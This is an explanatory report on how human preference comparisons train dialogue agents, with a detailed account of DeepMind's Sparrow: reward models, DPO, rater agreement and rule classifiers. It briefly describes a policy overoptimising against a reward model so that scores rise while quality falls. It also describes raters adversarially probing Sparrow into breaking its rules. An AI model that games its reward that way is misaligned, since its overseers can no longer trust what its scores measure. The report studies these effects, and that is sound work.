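# How human comparisons of responses train dialogue agents such as Sparrow

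## How a choice between two responses becomes training data

A dialogue agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that developers have trained to hold a conversation. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then usually trains on sample conversations that people have written. In a further stage, people read two or more of the model's responses to the same message and pick the better one. The developers then adjust the model to produce responses like the picked ones more often. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sparrow, a research agent that DeepMind presented in 2022, is an early example.

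In this report, a rater is anyone who judges responses, whether a paid crowdworker, a specialist or an ordinary user. A response is one candidate reply to a dialogue, and a comparison is one judgement of which of two responses to the same dialogue is better. Preference data is a collection of comparisons used for training. The policy is the dialogue model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses, so asking it the same question many times yields different answers, some more often than others. Developers normally give raters criteria such as helpfulness or honesty, but raters can reward other qualities, and the policy can learn something different from what the raters rewarded.

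### One comparison from start to finish

In an invented example, a user writes that their sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover and asks whether it is ruined. The developer samples two responses from the policy. Response A says in three sentences that the smell usually means the starter is short of food, that two feedings a day should clear it, and that mould or pink streaks would be a reason to throw it out. Response B is four paragraphs long. It opens with sympathy and ends by advising the user to throw the starter out, falsely claiming that the smell proves harmful bacteria have taken over.

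A rater reads the question and both responses on a web page and clicks on the one they prefer. The developer's software stores the dialogue so far, the chosen response and the rejected response as one record. Researchers write these as $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$, with *w* for the winner and *l* for the loser.

The developer gathers many thousands of such records and trains a second model on them. This preference reward model takes a dialogue and a response and returns a single number. After training, it should score A above B, and it should also give high scores to responses that resemble A on questions no rater has seen. The policy then generates new responses to a large set of questions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, though no person reads most of them. If all goes well, the next user with a smelly starter gets a response like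 A.

### Why raters compare, and where the method came from

The statistical half of the method is much older than language models. Louis Thurstone wrote on paired comparisons in 1927 and Ernst Zermelo in 1928. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) recounts that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it now carries their names. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable areas of application. The closely related Elo system rates chess players so that the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win.

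*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to modern reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to get more of a numerical reward. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. About 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, were enough to train a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, although nobody had written a reward function for that task.

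The team asked for comparisons because, in their working experience, people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Their experiment on comparisons and scores used computer-generated labels, so it tested which kind of label is easier to fit a model to, not which kind people give more consistently. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the simulated robots, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

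Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the procedure to language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to them and trained a policy to score highly on it. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human summaries. Developers train dialogue agents with the same sequence of steps.

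Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, also point out that comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Scoring each answer out of ten would be just as quick, but raters use the scale differently, so one may give a seven where another gives a five, and the same rater's standards may drift over an afternoon. Choosing between two responses shown together avoids most of this inconsistency.

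Many developers ask raters for a little more than a choice between two responses. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark their confidence on a nine-point scale. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale on which raters must favor one response. Lambert adds that, in practice, almost everyone reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

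### What a comparison leaves out

First, the label doesn't record how much better A was than B. Response B contained a factual error that would have made the user lose a healthy starter. If B had differed from A only by a misspelt word, the rater would still have chosen A and the label would have been the same.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this loss is fundamental. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has slightly better style on two others. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. They prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can identify the best available model for every possible set of preferences, because comparisons don't show how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to an improvement on another. Repeating each comparison would not help much, since raters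 would almost always choose correct spelling, just as they would almost always choose correct medical advice.

One remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five raters did this for over 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. A model trained on the stated sums predicted held-out sums with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This is some evidence that the sums are informative. However, a model trained on sums has an obvious advantage when it is tested on predicting sums, and no rater actually paid anything.

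The record also omits the reason for the choice. The rater may bake and have spotted the error in B, or may know nothing about yeast and prefer short answers. Liu and colleagues give a real example of this ambiguity from the PRISM dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a sentence about checking recent sources. The rater chose the second response, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious. A reward model can fit that choice by giving credit for any of these three qualities.

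Finally, a comparison cannot record that both responses are bad. If the rater has to choose one, the less bad response enters the dataset as the winner. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equal, and each then counted as half a winner. Raters could also mark the clips as impossible to compare, and the software then dropped the pair. Neither option recorded whether both clips were good or both were poor.

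### From choices to scores

To build a preference reward model, developers usually copy an existing language model, remove the final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, and attach a layer that outputs one number. Call the numbers for two responses $r_A$ and $r_B$. The Bradley–Terry model turns them into a predicted chance that a rater picks A:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

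When the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that A is chosen is 50%. As A's score rises further above B's, the prediction approaches 100%. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, which researchers abbreviate as $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For one record, the quantity to make small (the loss) is

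$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the chosen response, $r_l$ is the score of the rejected one, and log is the natural logarithm. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the records. (Sparrow's version extends the formula to a choice among several responses.)

| Score gap | Predicted win rate of the higher scorer | Loss if the rater picked it | Loss if the rater picked the other |
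|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A confident wrong prediction raises the loss far more than a confident right one lowers it, so the comparisons that the reward model currently gets wrong change it most.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a question changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. This is the mathematical form of the point about two bad responses. Stiennon and colleagues set a zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

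### When raters split

Suppose many raters judge the same pair of responses, and 60% pick A. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores that best fits this result is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every rater finds the pair close and would pick A six times out of ten, or 60% of raters firmly want the short answer, A, and 40% just as firmly want the long one, B. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores.

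A model can represent disagreement by giving each response a spread as well as a score, with wider spreads where opinions vary more. Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone cannot determine these spreads, because doubling every score and every spread leaves all the predicted choices the same. Their method also needs labels that mark whether each response, judged by itself, meets a low standard and whether it meets a high one.

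Developers rarely have the 60% figure needed to arrive at the 0.41 gap. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible. When several raters do judge a pair, developers commonly keep only the majority choice, which turns a 60/40 split into a plain win for A. The loss on such a record keeps falling as the gap widens, so only the other records and a limit on training keep the gap from growing. Datasets that preserve each rater's label are scarce, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026).

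In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets to see how reward models score pairs that divide raters. Excluding pairs with only slight preferences, raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The reward models scored the two responses about as far apart in these pairs as in pairs where raters agreed. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to majority choices in MultiPref gave the response it scored higher a 79% chance of winning where raters agreed, and still a 66% chance where most raters had called a tie.

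Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements and found mostly differences of taste, rather than slips that would average out over enough data. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. The three researchers who sorted the disagreements agreed only moderately about their causes, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between taste and error in MultiPref looks too large to come from inconsistent sorting.

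### From scores to a changed policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to earn high scores while staying close to where it started. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ is the average score over dialogues $x$ from the training set and responses $y$ that the policy generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs, so a summary that had become 100 times as probable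 as before lost 0.05 × log 100, about 0.23, from its score. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of high-scoring responses in small, bounded steps.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the raters and was fitted to a limited range of text. Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of weakening it. With light optimisation, raters liked the summaries better. With more, the predicted scores kept rising while raters' actual preference fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people edited summaries to improve them in ways that also shortened them, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the largest policy's reward model scored it higher 63% of the time.

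Even a faithful reward model can produce a policy more one-sided than its raters. The best policy under the objective has a known form:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The odds of A over B therefore shift by a factor of $\exp((r_A - r_B)/\beta)$. For the 60/40 pair, which has a gap of 0.41, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the starting model produced A and B equally often, the best policy produces A 98% of the time that it produces either. Practical training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction and can likewise amplify a bias that the raters share.

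A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use reranking, or best-of-N, which samples several responses to each message and sends the user the one with the highest score.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. Given a policy and its starting point, one can solve for the score:

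$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term is very expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same dialogue, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

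The symbols are the same as before. The first term inside the brackets is large if the chosen response has become more probable than it was in the starting model, and the second is large if the rejected one has. So direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the Bradley–Terry loss with a change in probability in place of the score. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the sourdough answer A and halved that of B. The implied gap is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the predicted win rate for A is about 53%. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and updates are weighted more heavily for pairs whose implied order is still wrong. The team found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

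DPO is simpler and takes less compute because it needs neither a separate reward model nor new responses during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. But it uses exactly the same comparison records, so any information they leave out is missing from its training too.

### Measuring agreement between raters

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters, or one rater on two occasions, make the same choice. With two options, raters who choose at random agree 50% of the time, so the baseline is 50%, not 0%. If ties are allowed and raters use all three answers equally often, chance agreement is 33%.

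Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, ran a shared chat room for questions and dismissed the raters who performed worst. Raters still agreed with one another on only 72% of comparisons in the training data. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on a subset where they had done many comparisons themselves, so careless rating can hardly be the main cause of the disagreement. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

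Raw rates are hard to compare across tasks because the chance level moves. Imagine raters who mark whether a response breaks a rule, with 90% of marks being "no". Two people marking at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

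where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. In the rule example, an agreement rate of 85% sounds high but gives an alpha of only 1 − 0.15/0.18, about 0.17. For choices between two responses in random order, 72% agreement gives 1 − 0.28/0.5, or 0.44. A related measure, Cohen's kappa, also has its zero at chance. Zhang and colleagues report a version of it that gives partial credit for near misses: 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

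Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of labels, and treat anything below 0.667 as unusable. Most preference data would not meet this standard, but the standard suits tasks that have a right answer. On a question of taste, a low alpha may accurately reflect that raters want different things. A high alpha also doesn't show that raters judged well. Two raters who know nothing about the subject and each pick the longer response nine times out of ten will agree on 82% of pairs, for an alpha of 0.64.

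## Sparrow: what raters saw and how they chose

Sparrow is a proof-of-concept dialogue agent built by DeepMind. It answers factual questions and follow-ups in conversation, and it can search Google and quote a passage from the results. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes two main tasks for raters. In one, raters read an unfinished dialogue and picked the best continuation, and these choices trained the preference reward model. In the other, raters tried to talk Sparrow into breaking a stated rule and then judged whether it had. Those judgements trained a separate rule reward model, which estimates whether a dialogue follows a given rule.

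### Choosing the next line

The first responses came from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The team placed a hand-written sample conversation before each dialogue, which was enough to make Chinchilla reply roughly like an assistant. Later rounds used responses from improved versions of the model.

Glaese and colleagues published a screenshot of the task with three replies. The user has asked whether a whale is a fish, and the replies appear below the question, each with a button marked "Best". One reply comes with a passage quoted from the web, one comes without, and the third may or may not have one. Two tick boxes let the rater mark all the replies as high quality or all as low quality. The reply the rater picks becomes part of the dialogue, and the next choice starts from there.

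In this task, the model wrote candidate lines for both the user and Sparrow, and raters picked the best line each time. (In Anthropic's project of the same period, people wrote the user's lines and chose between two responses.) The prompt for the user's role described someone deeply curious who asks natural follow-up questions. Sparrow's preference data therefore also contains judgements about what makes a good question, and the team later used these judgements to train the model to play the user.

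Using a model to write the user's messages makes data cheaper to collect, but it meant Sparrow's raters had to guess what an imaginary user wanted. Someone asking about their own smelly sourdough starter would know whether an answer had settled their question.

### The questions that came first

Before choosing, raters answered several questions with "yes", "no" or "not sure". They first said, before seeing any responses, whether the AI should search the internet to support its reply. They then judged separately whether each response was plausible, meaning "reasonable, on topic, could be true". If a response came with a quotation, they also said whether the quotation convinced them that the response was true. If it came without one, they said whether facts from the internet could support it.

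The quotation was a fragment of up to 500 characters from one search result, shown next to the response so that raters could check a claim without doing their own research. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), a summary for general readers, explains that Sparrow's answers are difficult even for experts to verify, so the team instead asked raters whether an answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.

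A supported answer can still be wrong. In one published example, a user asks which Shakespeare play is performed most. Sparrow answers that it is *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, which "has been staged 118 times", and the quoted passage gives the same number. But the website had counted stagings only within a sample of 1,000 productions. A rater who saw only the quoted passage would have had good reason to mark the answer as supported.

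The two tests came from GopherCite (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022), an earlier DeepMind model that answers single questions and backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Raters had to assume that Wikipedia, the source of the quotations in that task, was always correct. They often found GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were rarely truthful. One reason is that a document can support a claim while describing a superstition or a fictional world.

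Raters could also change their minds about whether Sparrow should search. In an evaluation, Sparrow sometimes answered without evidence after a rater had said that it should search. In 51% of these cases, the rater decided after reading the response that evidence wouldn't be useful.

Raters answered questions about which responses looked plausible and supported before they picked the best one. This probably made them give more weight to evidence than they would have otherwise. Glaese and colleagues report no comparison with raters who skipped the questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

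### Most choices were among four responses

About 65% of the new comparisons for Sparrow (32,405 out of 49,861) offered raters four responses, rather than the two usually mentioned in descriptions of RLHF. The team also reused 23,412 two-way comparisons from GopherCite. The counts below are from Glaese and colleagues. The last column, calculated from these counts, shows how many pairs each group yields if every comparison has one winner.

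| Responses offered | Comparisons | Pairs of winner and loser |
|---|---|---|
| 2, without evidence | 6,094 | 6,094 |
| 2, evidence optional | 5,083 | 5,083 |
| 3, evidence optional | 6,034 | 12,068 |
| 4, evidence optional | 32,405 | 97,215 |
| 5, evidence optional | 245 | 980 |
| 2, both with evidence (GopherCite) | 23,412 | 23,412 |

Showing four responses together saves time because the rater has to read and understand the prompt only once. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used four options for this reason in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI project on continuing stories and summarising text. Sparrow's team also wanted to learn more from each choice. They drew two of the four responses from a model that answered directly and two from a model that searched first, so a single choice gave them information about the quality of the answer, the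 quality of the search and whether evidence was worth showing at all.

The even split between responses with and without quotations matters because an uneven one could distort the results. Suppose half of all raters like quotations and half find them a nuisance. If three of the four responses had quotations, the raters who like them would divide their choices among those three, while the other raters would all pick the fourth. That response would then look far more popular than any other, even though raters were evenly divided about quotations.

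### From one choice to three training examples

When a rater saw responses A, B, C and D and picked C, the team turned the choice into three pairs: C over A, C over B and C over D. These pairs don't rank A, B and D against each other, so a close second and a distant fourth look the same in the data.

The team then added a third response to each pair, a "distractor" taken at random from another dialogue in the preference data. The four original candidates all answer the same question, so most are on topic, and a reward model trained only on them might never learn to penalise off-topic responses. With the distractor, a training example might contain a good answer about whales, a worse one, and a fluent but irrelevant paragraph about mortgage rates.

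The loss extends the Bradley–Terry loss to any number of responses:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{\exp(r_b)}{\sum_i \exp(r_i)}$$

Here $r_b$ is the score of the response the rater picked, and the sum runs over all responses in the example, including the distractor. The fraction is the predicted chance that a rater picks response $b$. With only two responses, it equals $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

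For example, suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1, the rejected response 0.5 and the distractor −2. The predicted chance of the rater's choice is $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0.5}+e^{-2})$, or about 60%, and the loss is 0.50. If the distractor had also scored 0.5, the predicted chance would be 45% and the loss 0.79. Training therefore pushes the distractor's score down, even though no rater compared it with the other two.

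Glaese and colleagues omit the minus sign from this term, as do Ziegler and colleagues, whose form they follow. Minimizing the term as printed would teach the model to give the chosen response the lowest possible score, so the omission must be a notational error.

The formula above is the first step of the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining option. In this model, the odds of picking C rather than A are $\exp(r_C - r_A)$ regardless of which other responses are shown. If the model is right, splitting each four-way choice into three pairs should therefore lead to the same scores as using the original choices.

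Splitting a choice into pairs reduces precision. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied full rankings and reward models that are linear in known features of the response. They proved that splitting the rankings into pairs still leads to the right scores given enough data, but that fitting each ranking as a whole makes better use of the same data. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) attributes the loss to discarding the joint structure of the ranking. Sparrow's raters named only a winner, so the proof doesn't directly apply, but the three pairs from one click are clearly not independent judgements. If the rater clicks on C by mistake, the mistake enters the data three times.

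When a response used evidence, the rater's choice also labelled the search behind it. The team stored each of these responses as a search query, a search result and a final reply, then made extra training examples that stopped after the query or after the result. These trained the reward model to predict, before any answer existed, whether a search would probably lead to a response that raters would choose. A sensible query would count as a losing one if it led to a clumsy answer that the rater rejected.

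### Ties and bad sets

In some rounds, raters could declare a tie. When they did, the training target was an equal chance of each response being preferred, so the loss was lowest when the reward model gave both the same score.

Raters could also mark every response as bad. To use this information, the reward model needs a fixed zero point, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. The full training loss adds one:

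$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \frac{\exp(r_b)}{\sum_i \exp(r_i)}\right] + \lambda\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$, uses raters' answers to the earlier questions by training the model to predict whether they found a response with evidence plausible and supported. The middle term is the loss on raters' choices, averaged over the data. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between predicting the answers and predicting the choices. The last term keeps scores centred on zero by penalising examples whose scores have a sum far from zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

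Because the average score was zero, the team could treat an "all bad" mark as if the rater had preferred an extra response with a score of exactly 0. If two bad responses both score 1, the loss is $\log(1 + 2e)$, or 1.86. If both score −1, it falls to 0.55. So the reward model learns to give bad responses negative scores, even when one of them is the best available. Glaese and colleagues describe no matching treatment for the box that marks all responses as high quality.

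### What "best" meant

The published screenshot of the instructions begins "Please select the best next statement" but is cut off before the end, so the paper doesn't give a full definition of "best". DeepMind describes the task as asking participants "which answer they like the most". Before starting, raters completed five to ten practice tasks written by the researchers and, after each, saw the correct answer with an explanation. Although the wording left the choice open, these examples must have conveyed some of the researchers' own idea of a good response.

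The reused GopherCite comparisons, about a third of the total, were made under much fuller instructions. Menick and colleagues told raters that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and that the goal was to find answers that the evidence justified. If only one answer was both plausible and supported, raters were to prefer it. Otherwise they could decide for themselves, but were advised to favor answers that were helpful, used natural English and required less reading. They also had to justify each choice in at least seven words. Sparrow's preference reward model therefore learned from two definitions of "better", one left mostly to the rater and one that put evidence first.

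The team asked raters to apply Sparrow's 23 rules only in separate conversations, one rule at a time. A rater might, for instance, see the rule against making assumptions about the user and try to get Sparrow to break it while keeping the conversation reasonable. The rater then marked whether Sparrow had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team reduced these marks to "break" or "follow" and dropped the unsure ones. They collected 14,576 such dialogues.

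| Group | Rules | Examples, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | No harmful generalisations about groups; no microaggressions |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | No threats; no insults |
| Posing as a person | 4 | No claims to have a body, feelings or a life history |
| Misinformation | 7 | No obvious falsehoods; no specific legal advice |
| General harm | 1 | No statements that could harm the user or anyone else |
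| Helpfulness | 4 | Stay on topic; don't repeat yourself |

Glaese and colleagues wrote the helpfulness rules after watching the starting model fail. The model rarely produced harmful language unless provoked, so they drew on published classifications of harmful language for the harm rules. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. The team kept each rule short enough for a rater to understand on its own, and they describe the set as incomplete.

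Separating the jobs lets raters concentrate, but the two sets of judgements can then conflict. Many of the people who chose the best response had never done a rule task, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that they sometimes picked rule-breaking responses without knowing it. A rater who likes a warm tone might well choose a reply in which Sparrow says it loves whales too. That choice would train the preference reward model to score the reply highly, even though the rule reward model would penalise it for claiming feelings.

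### Why "correct" and not "honest"

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Glaese and colleagues borrowed this list but replaced "honest" with "correct", because their methods "do not address honesty directly".

A statement is correct if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker takes to be true. A model that repeats a false date it has learned is incorrect but not dishonest, while one that gives the right date but internally represents another as true is correct but arguably not honest. Raters see only the reply and the quotation, so they cannot tell these cases apart. Glaese and colleagues expect that targeting honesty will require other tools, such as interpretability, the study of what a model represents internally.

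A response counts as "correct" here, roughly, if common sense or evidence from a trustworthy source supports each of its factual claims. This narrow definition excludes true statements that nobody has written down in a convenient place. The team didn't investigate which sources deserve trust.

### Specific rules against one general rule

The team tested whether one general rule against harm could replace the 23 rules, using 1,078 dialogues between raters and the prompted Chinchilla model. In 538 of them, raters tried to make the model break one specific harm rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break the general rule, and their instructions listed the specific rules as examples. Different raters then judged all the dialogues against all the harm rules. For each dialogue, two raters judged each rule, and no rater judged more than five rules.

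Raters agreed more about the specific rules than about the general rule. When the team merged the specific judgements into a single question, whether the model had broken any specific harm rule, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59). For the general rule, on the same dialogues, it was 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46). The improvement looks real, but 0.53 is well short of the usual minimum of 0.667. Agreement also varied between rules and was low for subtle ones, such as the rule against microaggressions.

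Raters given a specific rule were more likely to get Sparrow to break that rule than raters probing for harm in general. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which few people seem to think of as a harm even when it is listed as one. But at least 19 of the dialogues collected under the general rule, roughly 3%, contained harms that no specific rule covered, such as the release of hazardous information. This is a good reason to keep a general rule alongside the specific ones.

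The team then trained two classifiers on the 538 specific-rule dialogues. One read the text of a rule along with the dialogue and estimated whether the model had broken that rule. The other was trained only on whether each dialogue was safe or unsafe. The team compared the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen dialogue with a violation above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier that read the rules reached 0.85 and the other 0.77. With half the training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69, so the rules helped more when data was scarce. Needing less data is useful when collecting more means exposing people to more abuse.

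The classifier result is weaker evidence for specific rules than the agreement result is. The test set held only about 160 dialogues, and the two classifiers differed in more than their labels. The classifier with rules answered a written yes-or-no question, so it drew on what the language model had already learned about words such as "threat". The other used a new output layer that had to learn what "unsafe" meant from scratch. This difference may explain some of the gap.

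### The raters

The team recruited raters through an online crowdworking platform. All lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. About 81% described themselves as white, and 37% were between 25 and 34 years old. The judgments used to train Sparrow therefore came from a narrow group, even within the United Kingdom.

After the practice tasks, raters took comprehension checks, which were further examples where the right choice should be clear to anyone who had understood the task. For response choices and rule ratings, the team used data only from people who passed at least 75% of these checks. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues used a stricter filter, keeping only raters who agreed with the researchers' judgements at least 85% of the time, excluding ties. In the first round, 24 out of 100 candidates passed. A filter like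 this removes careful raters whose tastes differ from the researchers' as well as careless ones.

Because some rules required raters to provoke or read abusive language, the team surveyed their well-being and let them skip tasks without penalty. In 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%) taken after conversations meant to break a rule, raters reported a more negative effect than from similar tasks without harmful language. Among 209 raters who read and judged finished dialogues, 13 (6.2%) reported the same. Their rate may be higher because they had to read a conversation before they could decide to skip it. An earlier study of toxic language found a rate of 62.3%, but its design and raters were too different for a direct comparison.

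The Sparrow team limited how many ratings they collected for the more distressing rules, and raised the limits only when raters reported no ill effects. With these limits, they collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions, but only 284 for the rule against sexual aggression. The four rules against posing as a person account for about 43% of all rule ratings.

### How often they agreed

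Glaese and colleagues measured agreement in an evaluation where raters chose the best of three responses, one from the model under test and two from prompted versions of Chinchilla. Leaving out ties, raters agreed 67% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, which the researchers call "fairly low".

If the three models' responses had been equally popular, chance agreement would have been 33%, and an agreement rate of 67% would have given an alpha of about 0.5. The actual alpha was lower, which suggests that raters favoured one model. For example, if they picked one model's responses 56% of the time and each of the others' 22%, chance agreement would rise to 41% and alpha would be 0.44. Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rate on pairs of summaries implies the same alpha. The extra instructions, evidence and preliminary questions in Sparrow's task did not produce noticeably higher agreement,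 although the two tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

Glaese and colleagues don't report agreement on the four-way choices that make up most of their new data. The closest comparison is a study by Ziegler and colleagues, in which people chose among four short texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their hired raters matched the researchers' choices 46% of the time on summaries and 38% of the time when choosing story continuations for positive tone. When four candidates come from the same model, several are often about equally good, so even people who understand the task the same way will pick different ones.

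## Sparrow: what the choices did to the model

Glaese and colleagues used the raters' choices in three ways. They fine-tuned Chinchilla on the responses raters preferred. They used the reward models to pick the best of several candidate responses during a conversation. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model to write responses that the reward models would score highly.

Fine-tuning on preferred responses is the simplest of these. The model trains to predict the winning response word by word, just as it first trained on ordinary text. It doesn't train on the losing responses, so if a rater picked C over A, B and D, the model learns to imitate C but not what was wrong with the others. The fine-tuned model then became the starting point for reinforcement learning.

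### Picking the best of eight responses

For reranking, Sparrow writes eight candidate responses at each turn, and the user sees only the one with the highest combined score from the two reward models. Some candidates quote a search result and others don't, so this step also determines whether the user sees evidence.

The two kinds of score need converting before they can be combined. A preference score can be any number, while a rule score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how likely the response is to keep the rules. The team put both on the same scale and multiplied them:

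$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}} \times q$$

Here $r$ is the response's preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score, and $q$ is the rule score. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula again. It gives the predicted chance that a rater would pick this response over one with an average score.

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into one company's shares. One candidate response recommends it warmly and in detail. Its preference score is one point above average, so the fraction is 0.73, but its rule score is only 0.6 because it probably breaks the rule against financial advice. This gives a combined score of 0.73 × 0.6 = 0.44. Another candidate explains the risk of holding a single share and leaves the decision to the user. It has an average preference score and a rule score of 0.95, so it ranks higher, with a combined score of 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475.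 The warm recommendation would have needed a rule score above 0.65 to rank first.

Multiplying also keeps a response from scoring above its rule score, because the fraction never exceeds 1. A response with a rule score of 0.4 can score at most 0.4, however much raters would like it.

### Training on its own conversations

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model. The reward for each of Sparrow's responses was

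$$R = r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i - a\,T - b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{bad format}]$$

where $q_i$ is the rule reward model's estimate that the response keeps rule $i$, $n$ is the number of rules and $T$ is the length of the response. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the penalties for length and for a badly formatted response. A length penalty was a sensible precaution, given the bias towards long text in Stiennon and colleagues' reward model.

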